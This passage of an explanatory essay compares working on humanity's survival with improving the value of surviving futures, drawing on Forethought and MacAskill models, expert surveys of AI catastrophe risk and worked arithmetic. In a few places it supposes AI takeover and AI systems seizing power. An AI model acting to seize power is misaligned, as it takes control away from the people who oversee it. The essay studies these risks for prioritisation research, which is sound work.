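(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.53.

Now suppose the gap is a hundred times as important on the view without a ceiling. The weighted average becomes

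(100 × 0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 102 = 0.016.

The result is more than 30 times lower, even though the future and the person's confidence in each view are the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most plausible ways of comparing theories give more weight to views without a ceiling, but they also think such comparisons are too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

### Value as a product of many factors

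MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of many factors than a sum. Future people might have to treat digital minds well, understand what makes a life go well, settle space fairly and get many other things right. A serious failure in one area could lose most of the value, however well they did in the others.

Some choices have no safe option. If digital minds have no rights, their owners might exploit them on a huge scale, but if they can all vote, they could soon outnumber humans and end whatever is distinctively valuable about human society. Scale also matters on views that place no upper limit on value, since an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would use only about one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Present-day society may already contain errors of this size. Farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable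 conditions, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, which sounds fairly good. The product is

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 = 0.021.

If the third score were 0.90 instead of 0.03, the product would be about 0.64.

The essay also considers a model in which each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. To get F, the average has to be divided by the value of the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile:

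| Number of factors | Average product | Best feasible product | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% |

These results are close to the figures that MacAskill has given for F, but changing the number of factors changes the result. The model also assumes that doing well on one factor doesn't make success on another more likely, though a society's wisdom might affect how well it does on most of them. If all five factors always had the same score, the average product would rise to 0.17 and F to about 17%. Success on one factor may also partly make up for failure on another, as when a less varied society is happier. The model shows how F could be low in a world that seems to be doing well, but it can't establish how low F is.

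### A weaker version of Dichotomy

Some defenders of Maxipok think it needs only a much weaker assumption to work as a rule of thumb. Perhaps most lock-ins that would predictably make the future worse would destroy more than 90% of its value, in which case preventing them would count as reducing existential risk. Maxipok could then guide people well even if a few futures lay between the clusters.

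Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Suppose a permanent constitution would reduce the value of the future from 0.5 to 0.04. That is a 92% loss, so the constitution is an existential catastrophe on Greaves's 90% test. On Forethought's strict test, civilisation has survived and F has fallen. But both sides could support the same campaign against the constitution.

They would still disagree about smaller permanent losses, such as the world government that makes civilisation 5% less valuable, or a treaty that gives half of space to people who waste it. Under the weaker assumption, such cases are uncommon among the lock-ins that matter. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence. Without that evidence, anyone following the rule would have to check whether the largest gains available were gains in survival.

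Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because rival governments can more easily agree on preventing the end of the world than on which values should last forever. But some ways of raising F don't require agreement on values. Governments could write expiry dates into treaties on space and digital rights, or temporarily ban claims to resources beyond Earth, so that later generations could decide.

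### Why people today might be able to change F

A low F gives people today a reason to act only if they can make a lasting difference, which lock-in would make possible. Besides a constitution enforced by AGI, *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that the division of space could cause lock-in. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are so far apart, distant targets would be hard to hit, and defenders could surround themselves with dust. The first to claim star systems might then keep them indefinitely.

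Earlier events could matter by influencing who makes those decisions. A dictator might hold power for ten years and use the time to secure another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, the dictator could use it to make the regime permanent. Defending a democracy now might therefore affect the far future even if no ordinary government lasts that long.

Such arrangements might be less permanent than they look. An AI that enforces a constitution would have to keep learning about the world, and what it learned could change how it understood its own goals. Even a regime with a one-in-a-million chance of collapse each year would last about a million years on average, a thousandth of a billion-year future. Borders in space might last longer than the values of the people who drew them, so the case for changing F doesn't depend entirely on making values permanent.

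### What an estimate of 10% means

Estimates of F are judgments rather than measurements, and MacAskill's own estimate rose roughly tenfold when he reconsidered some arguments. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be. After hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, he raised the figure to nearly 10%, and after studying them further he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

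The evidence consists of thought experiments, the history of moral change, a few facts about how people spend money and rate their experiences, and simple models whose inputs nobody can check. It is good reason to doubt that F is almost 0 or almost 1. But it is too weak to show whether F is 5% or 20%, and people with different moral views could reasonably give figures outside that range.

F is an average, so a typical surviving future can be worth much less than 0.1 even when F is 0.1. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people converge or trade well enough to reach an average of 0.45, and an 80% chance that they reach only 0.01. F is then 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.098, and about 92% of it comes from the first case. Someone who became convinced that convergence and trade would fail should lower F to 0.01, or raise it to 0.45 if convinced they would succeed.

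## Comparing the room for improvement in survival and in value

Whether poor futures are a bigger problem than catastrophe depends on both S, the probability of survival, and F, the value given survival. Almost none of the many published estimates of the danger from AI are estimates of S.

### Estimates of catastrophe

In 2023 the best-known survey of AI researchers asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). This question set no time limit, and other versions, including one limited to the next 100 years, produced medians of 5% or 10% (AI Impacts, *FAQ*).

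More recent forecasts cover different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how far AI advances by 2030:

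| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15% by 2100.

Another study seems far more alarming, but its definition of catastrophe includes events far less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. According to the University of Queensland (2026), these experts think 18 of the 24 are each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce the risks. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses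 (which single hurricanes have caused), or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

In March 2026, the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner compare this with Ord's estimate of one in six. They describe Ord's figure as a probability of extinction, but it covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so the two estimates are less comparable than they look.

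Individuals' estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. An Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% is specifically for AI killing everyone, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance at 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

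### Why the chance of extinction is not 1 − S

Subtracting one of these figures from 100% does not give S. The chance of extinction leaves out near-worthless dictatorships and includes extinctions followed by a valuable successor. Forecasts of catastrophe can include a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, even though the rest might recover completely. Forecasts about AI alone leave out engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

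Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of human extinction this century, and that in a fifth of those cases a successor would use the future well. They also think there is an 8% chance that people survive but the future is nearly worthless. Then 1 − S is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.12, so S is 0.88 rather than 0.95.

MacAskill's illustrative S of 0.8 implies a 20% risk, four times the researchers' median. A risk that high is plausible for a category that includes dictatorships and disasters unrelated to AI, but no survey has measured the risk for that category.

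### Two ways to compare the shortfalls

The simplest way to compare S and F is to raise each by one percentage point. Since the expected value is S × F, raising S adds 0.01 × F and raising F adds 0.01 × S. A percentage point of F is therefore worth S/F times as much as one of S. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, it is worth 8 times as much.

But a percentage point is a much larger share of one problem than of the other. Raising S from 0.80 to 0.81 removes a twentieth of the risk of catastrophe, while raising F from 0.10 to 0.11 removes only a ninetieth of the shortfall in value. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, Forethought prefers to compare equal shares. Cutting the risk by 1% adds 0.01 × (1 − S) × F, and cutting the shortfall in F by 1% adds 0.01 × S × (1 − F). Dividing the second by the first gives

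S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

which is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 36 in this example.

Both ratios favour F exactly when S is greater than F. For the second ratio, S(1 − F) > F(1 − S) expands to S − SF > F − SF, which simplifies to S > F. The same problem is therefore always larger by both measures, though how much larger can differ enormously between them.

Forethought publishes ratios for three pairs of estimates that it considers reasonable. The table gives them with the 0.8 and 0.1 example, and with all gains in basis points of the best feasible future:

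| S | F | Gain from one point of S | Gain from one point of F | Ratio | Gain from cutting 1 − S by 1% | Gain from cutting 1 − F by 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 50 | 65 | 1.3 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 10 | 80 | 8 | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 | 95 | 19 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |

The last row corrects a slip in the published table for proportional cuts. For S at 0.99 and F at 0.01, Forethought lists gains of 0.0001 and 0.9801, or 1 and 9,801 basis points. Those are the gains from solving each problem entirely. A 1% cut in either problem gains a hundredth as much, so the ratio is still 9,801.

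The proportional ratio is very sensitive to S when S is high, because there is little risk left to remove. If F is 0.1, the ratio is 171 when 1 − S is 5%, the researchers' median, and about 47 when 1 − S is 16.2%, their mean. The ratio also depends on which outcomes count as catastrophe and which as poor survival. For example, counting AI takeover as survival raised it from 36 to about 92.

Forethought estimates overall that poor futures are about 100 times as large a problem as catastrophe, which is roughly the ratio for an S of 0.9 and an F of 0.08. That may be too high for someone who is unsure which row of the table is right. Such a person should average the gains, not the ratios. If the three published rows are equally likely, a 1% cut in the risk of catastrophe gains 5.9 basis points on average and a 1% cut in the shortfall in F gains 73.6, a ratio of only 12. Almost all of the average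 gain from survival work comes from the first row, where surviving futures are worth a lot. To get a ratio of 100 from these rows, the first would need less than a 5% chance of being right, with the other two equally likely.

### Why the larger problem may not deserve more money

The universe will eventually run down, which is a problem of enormous scale, but nobody should fund work on it because nobody can do anything about it. Effective altruists usually judge a problem by its scale, tractability and neglectedness, and these can be defined so that they multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

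good per dollar = (good from solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per dollar)

The first term is scale, which is why Forethought compares 1% cuts. The second is tractability. The third is neglectedness, since a dollar is a larger share of a smaller budget.

Forethought guesses that work on improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, counting both money and labour and adjusting for quality. Most people don't want to die, so they will probably spend more on survival as the dangers become clearer. Scribner writes that warnings about AI doom were breaking into the mainstream by September 2026, which fits this expectation. Far fewer people care how a distant galaxy gets used, or whether a misaligned AI that kills everyone produces a slightly better future afterwards. Even popular causes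 can contain neglected problems. For example, many people oppose autocracy, but few work on preventing military coups that use AI.

MacAskill supports this argument with the earlier estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a small risk of total catastrophe. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, objects that the value of a statistical life is a measure for choosing between small investments, and that the government would spend far more per life to free hostages. This objection is a good reason not to treat $1 trillion as a forecast of spending, but the claim about neglectedness depends only on a large difference in demand.

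A more serious difficulty is that improving the future often means deciding who will have power over it. With some deliberate cynicism, Tyler John, a grantmaker in the same discussion, describes such work as a long-term power grab by people with particular values. Powerful people already compete hard for control, so in that sense the area isn't neglected. John thinks the least contested projects are those that don't shift power until the distant future.

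### How tractable work on F might be

Forethought considers tractability the weakest part of its case and guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. If people want to survive but don't realise how much danger they are in, showing them the danger may be enough to get them to act. Work on F may require persuading people to care about something new or to act against their own interests. For example, owners of AI systems would lose money if those systems had welfare rights.

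Work on survival also includes more projects that one organisation can do alone. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and a company can invest in alignment research. By contrast, rules on AI rights or space usually need legislation, often in several countries.

Timing is another problem. Decisions about distant star systems may come late in a period of very rapid AI progress, when huge numbers of AI researchers could be working on them and today's proposals could be obsolete. Forethought thinks this is often reason to discount the value of present work heavily, but even a 90% discount, it says, can leave a high expected value. It also says work on neglected parts of F looks better if AGI is at least three years away, since new fields take years to produce results.

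Forethought argues, however, that tractability rarely varies as much as scale or neglectedness. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. If a doubling solves 10% of a typical problem, it solves 1% of one that is ten times less tractable. Solving 10% of that harder problem takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. A single doubling would solve all of a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy.

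Forethought's lower guess, that work on F is 100 times less tractable than that typical problem, is very pessimistic. By the same arithmetic, doubling the budget would solve only 0.1% of the problem, and solving 10% would take 100 doublings, which no civilisation could afford. The work could still be worth funding, because doubling a tiny budget costs little and solving 0.1% of a shortfall of 0.9 is worth 7.2 basis points when S is 0.8.

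Forethought is most persuaded by the argument that AI safety and pandemic prevention also looked intractable a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Research and new organisations changed that. This is encouraging, but the evidence is mostly that people now have useful-looking jobs, and it doesn't show how much risk they have removed. Both examples are also successes, and other early fields may have got nowhere.

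Forethought suggests starting with early versions of later problems, as safety researchers do when they test methods on today's models. People can decide which values to give current AI systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. They can also write rules for asteroid mining that might become precedents for dividing up other star systems.

### What happens to the hundredfold advantage

Forethought says that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. If so, the difference in scale means that an extra dollar spent on F does about 100 times as much good as a dollar spent on S. Yet Forethought concludes only that F is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as S, and that personal fit will often decide which one someone should work on. If the ratio were really 100, personal fit would rarely matter, because someone would have to be 100 times better at safety work to justify choosing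 it.

The ranges don't explain the difference. If work on F has a hundredfold advantage in scale, is 10 times more neglected and is 100 times less tractable, it still comes out ahead by a factor of 10. If it is instead 100 times more neglected and 10 times less tractable, the factor is 1,000. Work on F would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable to be equal to work on survival.

The two claims are consistent if returns are logarithmic, although Forethought doesn't spell this out. The gain from the next dollar is then proportional to a problem's scale times its tractability, divided by the resources already in use. The best split of a budget therefore gives each problem money in proportion to its scale times its tractability. If F has 100 times the scale of S and is 10 to 100 times less tractable, it should eventually get between one and ten times as much money. "Comparable priority"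 fits the lower end of that range. But while spending on F is only a tenth or a hundredth of spending on S, the next dollar does far more good on F, and it would continue to do more good there until F's budget had grown about a hundredfold.

However, the hundredfold figure is probably too high. Besides the problem with averaging ratios, tractability may be much lower than the argument about doublings suggests, because people may not know which changes would help. If a reform has a 51% chance of raising F by some amount and a 49% chance of lowering it by the same amount, its expected benefit is 2% of that amount, a fiftieth of what it would be if the reform were certain to help. Work on survival can backfire too, but people can usually be more confident that preventing a pandemic is good than that a particular constitution is.

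So the estimates give a reason to spend more on F than people do now, particularly on research into what works, but they are too rough to justify moving most of the money away from S.

### The debate on the EA Forum

From 17 to 23 March 2025, a few months before Forethought published its case, members of the EA Forum debated the statement that "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction", on the margin, "than increasing the value of futures where we survive". According to *Announcing*, the post that introduced the event, users could vote by placing their avatar on a scale from "strong disagree" to "strong agree".

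Footnotes defined "on the margin" as wherever the next talented person or funder without a preference would do the most good, and "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth. They also defined increasing the value of futures as doing so by means other than reducing extinction risk.

Many of the arguments in *Discussion Thread* were about tractability. One person agreed with the statement mainly because they doubted anyone's ability to improve surviving futures, and another thought F was probably more important but much harder to change. A third argued that extinction is one of very few things whose effects people can expect to last. Some supporters also thought that preventing extinction is worthwhile under far more moral views than any particular plan for the future, and that people might regret many of today's plans in a century.

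Some of those who disagreed thought the future might be worse than nothing. Others thought self-interest already gives everyone a reason to prevent extinction, while few people are thinking about what to do after AGI arrives. Someone replied that environmentalists, libertarians and the left all want to improve the future. That is a fair objection to the claim that nobody works on F, but most of those movements don't plan for a world with AGI.

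In the symposium, Mogensen asked whether the case for F depends on lock-in, since later generations could otherwise undo changes to values and institutions. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. If Mogensen is right and lock-in is also unlikely, the effects of most work on F would fade, and scale ratios that assume permanent improvements would be far too high.

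The definition of "our" caused the most confusion. Under it, an AI takeover that killed every human might not count as extinction, because the AI also originated on Earth. Moorhouse therefore put the chance of extinction this century far below 1%. MacAskill preferred to ask whether Earth would pass a point of no return this century, after which no technologically capable species would evolve there again, and guessed the chance was 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, doubted that AI successors would be alive or matter morally, and put the risk at about 90% if there is no moratorium.

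Tremlett said that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value should count as extinction. One voter had ignored the footnote, and another objected that counting it that way would build a moral judgement into the question. Two people who both supported work to prevent an AI takeover could therefore vote in opposite directions, because one saw that work as preventing extinction and the other as improving the future.

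### If catastrophe is likely

The case for F doesn't require survival to be nearly secure, though people who expect catastrophe often object that it does. If F is 0.1, poor futures are the larger problem in scale whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 90%. At a risk of 70%, the two ratios are 3 and about 3.9. But differences in tractability could easily outweigh an advantage that small, so a low S greatly weakens the case for F even when S is greater than F.

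High estimates of the risk also often depend on a condition. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a March 2026 Harvard event on a book that predicts superintelligent AI would kill everyone. After the event, the respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, but the question assumed that nobody impedes AI development. The respondents had also chosen to attend and had just heard the arguments from Soares, who co-wrote the book. Colbourn's 90% has a similar condition. Someone who accepts that estimate, but sees a 30% chance of a moratorium that would cut the risk to 10%, should put S at 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

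Pessimists can reply that the AI researchers in surveys are too optimistic because many of them don't know the main arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this some support, finding that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. However, people who already find AI frightening are more likely to study those concepts, so the pessimism of those who know them best could partly reflect who chooses to learn them.

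People who combine a low S with a high F disagree most strongly with Forethought. They might think that aligning superintelligence is very difficult, but that a society which managed it would have superintelligent help with everything else and would achieve nearly the best feasible future. If S is 0.1 and F is 0.9, a percentage point of S is worth nine times as much as one of F, and a 1% cut in the risk of catastrophe is worth 81 times as much as a 1% cut in the shortfall in F. To change their minds about which problem is larger, Forethought would have to show either that survival is much more likely than they think or that a society able to align superintelligence could still waste most of the future.

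## When survival and value depend on each other

An asteroid is as likely to destroy a peaceful society as a violent one, but a nuclear war is more likely to destroy a violent one. Deflecting the asteroid and preventing the war therefore tend to save different kinds of world. Most of the calculations so far have treated every saved world as worth F, the average value of surviving futures. That is right if a world's chance of survival is unrelated to how good its future would be, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

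### Which worlds an action saves

*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) uses two guesses about human psychology to explain the problem. Violence may keep declining until people live in permanent peace, or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain and keep causing mass torture and world wars. Someone who thinks the future is good on average but terrible if people stay violent would find the risk of a world-ending war almost comforting, because such a war would mostly prevent futures that would have been terrible.

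Suppose a peaceful future is worth 0.3, a violent one is worth −0.1, and there is a 60% chance that people will become peaceful. Deflecting an asteroid then saves a world worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.14 on average. But suppose only a violent species would destroy itself in a nuclear war. Preventing the war then saves a world worth −0.1, which does harm even though human survival is good on average.

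This matters even if nobody finds out that they prevented a war, because their work makes a difference only in worlds where a war would otherwise have happened.

Readers of the post pointed out that a nuclear war could also start by accident. If accidents are equally likely in both kinds of world and would cause half of all nuclear wars, preventing a war saves a world worth 0.02 on average. If accidents would cause nine in ten, the figure is 0.116, not far below the 0.14 for deflecting an asteroid. Trammell conceded that preventing nuclear war might not be very different from deflecting asteroids.

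Another reader argued that human nature can change a lot over centuries, so a war narrowly avoided now is weak evidence of how people will behave in the distant future. Trammell accepted this as an objection to the example but replied that facts about technology could also link the danger to the value of the future.

Someone else guessed the correction would rarely matter, because how good the future will be depends mostly on broad considerations, such as people's tendency to seek happiness. Trammell called it "totally plausible" that a full analysis would support simply reducing existential risk, but wanted to see the analysis first. In 2022 Lukas Gloor commented that he often used Trammell's reasoning but wasn't sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion.

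### A well-run world and a badly run one

Forethought gave a numerical example in 2025, in the supplement that Trammell wrote with MacAskill. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and nobody knows which:

| | Well-run world | Badly run world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
| Value if it survives | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The overall risk is 20%, so the chance of survival, S, is 0.8. The simple average of the two values is 0.10, but F is higher because well-run worlds survive more often. Out of 100 possible worlds, 49 well-run ones and 31 badly run ones survive, which gives

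F = (49 × 0.19 + 31 × 0.01) / 80 = 0.12.

The expected value of the future is S × F, or about 0.096. Multiplying 0.8 by the simple average instead gives 0.08, which is too low by a sixth.

The other 20 worlds are lost. Of these, 19 are badly run and one is well run, so their average value would have been

(1 × 0.19 + 19 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.019.

Forethought compares this 1.9% with the simple average of 10% and concludes that raising S is about a fifth as valuable as it seemed. If the comparison is with F, the average among survivors, the figure is about a sixth. Eliminating existential catastrophe would raise the expected value of the future by only 4%, from 0.096 to 0.10.

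The 1.9% figure is not right for every action, however. It applies to a project that cuts both risks by the same proportion, such as a technique that stops one AI takeover in ten wherever it would have happened. A project that cuts both risks by one percentage point saves equal numbers of well-run and badly run worlds, worth 10% on average. The table compares several actions:

| Action | Well-run worlds saved per 100 | Badly run worlds saved per 100 | Average value of a saved world | Gain in basis points of the best feasible future |
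|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut both risks by a tenth | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.019 | 3.8 |
| Cut both risks by one percentage point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Remove all risk from well-run worlds | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 19 |
| Remove all risk from badly run worlds | 0 | 19 | 0.01 | 19 |

Cutting both risks by a tenth raises S by two percentage points but does less than half as much good as the project that raises S by one. Making well-run worlds completely safe does as much good as doing the same for badly run worlds, although it saves only a nineteenth as many worlds. So a funder who ranks projects by their effect on S could easily choose one that does less good.

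The split in *Beyond Existential Risk* is still exact here, but its two parts are easy to misread. Cutting both risks by a tenth has an existential impact of +24 basis points and a trajectory impact of −20. F falls from 0.120 to 0.118 only because more of the badly run worlds now survive, not because the project has made any future worse.

Selection matters much less for work on F. A well-run world has a 98% chance of survival and a badly run one has a 62% chance, so raising the value of a surviving future by one percentage point adds 0.98 points of expected value in the first and 0.62 in the second. Selection can change the value of such work by a factor of at most about 1.6, compared with 19 for saving a world. MacAskill therefore treats the argument as a reason to favour work on F.

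How much it favours F depends on Forethought's illustrative numbers. Suppose instead that well-run worlds have a 15% risk and a value of 0.12, and badly run ones have a 25% risk and a value of 0.08. Surviving worlds are then worth 0.101 on average and lost ones would have been worth 0.095, so the correction is tiny. It seems reasonable to expect societies that mismanage dangerous technology to mismanage other things too, but nobody has measured how strong the connection is.

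### When danger now predicts danger later

Worlds that need saving this century may also be more dangerous in later centuries. MacAskill notes that nobody knows how high the yearly risk of catastrophe is, and that most preventable catastrophes are in worlds where that risk is high. Someone who has just prevented one should therefore expect more danger later.

Thorstad's Simple Model in *High risk, low reward* shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the risk per century is either 20% or 0.1%, with equal odds. A world that survives this century has an expected value of five centuries at the higher risk and 1,000 at the lower. If this century's risk is cut by the same proportion in both cases, 99.5% of the worlds saved are high-risk, so a saved world is worth about 10 centuries on average, compared with about 560 for the average surviving world.

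This qualifies MacAskill's earlier reply that lasting risk reduces the value of work on S and work on F equally. That holds if people know how high the risk is. If they don't, cutting this century's risk mostly saves worlds with short futures, while a lasting improvement in F does most of its good in worlds with long ones. The effect is weaker if AI is likely to end the time of perils, because a world that is dangerous now could then be safe later.

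### Dangerous worlds with more to gain

Forethought also gives an opposing argument. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computation. If they could get a great deal, AI could become dangerously capable sooner, which makes a takeover more likely, but the same computation could also produce more of whatever is valuable. Worlds saved from AI takeover would therefore be more likely than average to have very efficient algorithms, and so more potential value.

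For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that highly efficient algorithms are possible. If they are, the risk of takeover is 30% and a surviving future is worth 0.18. If they aren't, the risk is 10% and a surviving future is worth 0.02. S is again 0.8. The average surviving world is worth 0.09, but the average world saved from takeover would be worth 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.14. Cutting both risks by the same proportion is therefore worth about 50% more than you would calculate from F.

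The calculation has to measure both cases against the same fixed best feasible future. Better algorithms would also raise the value of the best future people could achieve, so if an analyst gave each case its own scale, both futures might come out at 10% of their maximums, and the calculation would leave out the extra value.

Forethought thinks the argument from badly run worlds is stronger than the one from algorithmic efficiency, because it is unclear how closely efficiency is linked to either takeover risk or value. That is a weak reason to prefer it, since the link between bad management and low value is also unclear. Efficiency also matters mainly for AI risk, whereas a badly run society is in more danger from almost everything, so people who work on pandemics or nuclear war have little reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

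### Working on value when survival is unlikely

If S is 0.8, guaranteeing survival multiplies the expected value of the future by at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, assuming the saved worlds are as good as those that would have survived anyway. If S is 0.01, guaranteeing survival multiplies it by 100. Raising F to its maximum could increase expected value by a larger factor only if F is below 1% of that maximum.

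Some pessimists about AI see further reasons not to work on F when survival is unlikely. Such work helps only in worlds that survive, and those worlds may be very strange. For example, someone may have seized power in a coup, terrorists may have destroyed the data centres, or civilisation may have collapsed and lost most of its knowledge. Pessimists argue that such worlds are more varied and harder to reason about, and that the upheavals which saved them would probably erase earlier work.

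Unlikely surviving worlds aren't always strange, although strange worlds are harder to reason about. Suppose a pessimist is 80% confident that alignment is hard enough to make catastrophe 98% likely, and otherwise puts the risk at 20%. The chance of survival, S, is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.176. In 91% of the surviving worlds, alignment was easier than the pessimist expected, and politics and the economy might look quite ordinary.

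Pessimists allow an exception for luck. If survival depended entirely on the random numbers that developers use to start one training run, and only 1% of those numbers led to a safe AI, the surviving worlds would be normal in every other way. Pessimists who make this argument expect worlds saved by upheaval to outnumber worlds saved by luck, but that depends on the probabilities. If luck saves 1% of all worlds and upheavals save another 4%, a fifth of the surviving worlds are ordinary.

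Planning can be harder when humanity could survive for very different reasons. Governments might take early warnings seriously, or they might blunder into a war that stops AI development. Giving governments more power over AI companies might then raise F by 0.02 in the first kind of world and lower it by 0.02 in the second. If the two are equally likely, the expected change in F is zero.

But a low S can also make the surviving worlds more alike. In the earlier example, someone sees a 30% chance of a moratorium on advanced AI and so puts S at 0.34. In that case, 79% of the surviving worlds have had a moratorium, so that person could plan for how a society should use the extra time.

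Upheaval is a good reason to discount some kinds of work on F. If a law would stay in force in 90% of ordinary histories but only 30% of histories with a major upheaval, the upheaval cuts its value to a third. Moral arguments, research and plans for rebuilding institutions might last better, since people can use them after a government falls. Some upheavals may make such work more useful, because people setting up new institutions need ideas about how to design them.

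Pessimists are right that a low chance of survival (S) makes it harder to work on the value of surviving futures (F), but how much harder depends on why they expect catastrophe and what might prevent it.

### When the outcome may already be settled

Work on F might also be less effective if the future is almost certain to go well or almost certain to go badly, and people don't know which. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) models this possibility in terms of p, the probability that a surviving civilisation achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future. This differs from F, which is an average.

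The model assumes that a unit of effort always changes the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same small amount α. The probability then rises by about α × p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%. If people are unsure about p, the expected gain is

α × [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)]

where p̄ is their average estimate of p, and Var(p) is its variance.

If p is known to be 10%, the gain is 0.09α. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that p is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 91%. The average is still 10%, but the expected gain falls to 0.017α, less than a fifth as much.

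On Forethought's best guesses, uncertainty about p cuts the expected gain from work on a great future by about 60%. It also makes work on survival less effective, but to a smaller degree, because past events such as nuclear near misses give people some evidence about the danger. After this adjustment, work on survival looks about twice as good relative to work on a great future as it did before. This correction is modest compared with the hundredfold difference in scale that Forethought estimates, and it relies on guesses about how p is distributed.

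The essay also argues that survival and a great future are likely to be correlated, since competent civilisations are probably better at achieving both. A newsletter summary of Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* offers the rule of thumb that, when factors multiply, people working on one should act as if they are optimistic about the others. In the two-worlds example, someone working on F should plan as if the world has a 61% chance of being well run, because 61% of surviving worlds are. Someone working on S should pay particular attention to dangers that even a well-run world would face, because saving such a world is worth 19 times as much as saving a badly run one.

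### Actions that move both factors

Some policies could raise S and F together. Forethought suggests, for example, giving AI systems rights to good treatment and to payment for their work. This could slow AI development and give the systems less reason to seize power. It would also be good for the systems themselves if they can be harmed or benefited. But a country that adopted such rules alone might fall behind less scrupulous rivals, so the policy would probably need an international agreement.

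Slowing AI development could also improve both the chance of survival and the value of surviving futures. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The delay would give safety researchers more time to reduce the risk of takeover, and societies more time to decide how to share power and what rights to give digital minds. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a delay of that length would take almost nothing away from the value of the long-term future, though it could greatly harm people alive now.

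The main obstacle is competition. If either the United States or China slows down, the other might speed up to try to overtake it. Forethought has some hope of cooperation, because leaders in both countries have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months, and each country would probably find out if the other broke an agreement. They would also face the same choice repeatedly, so each could reward the other's restraint.

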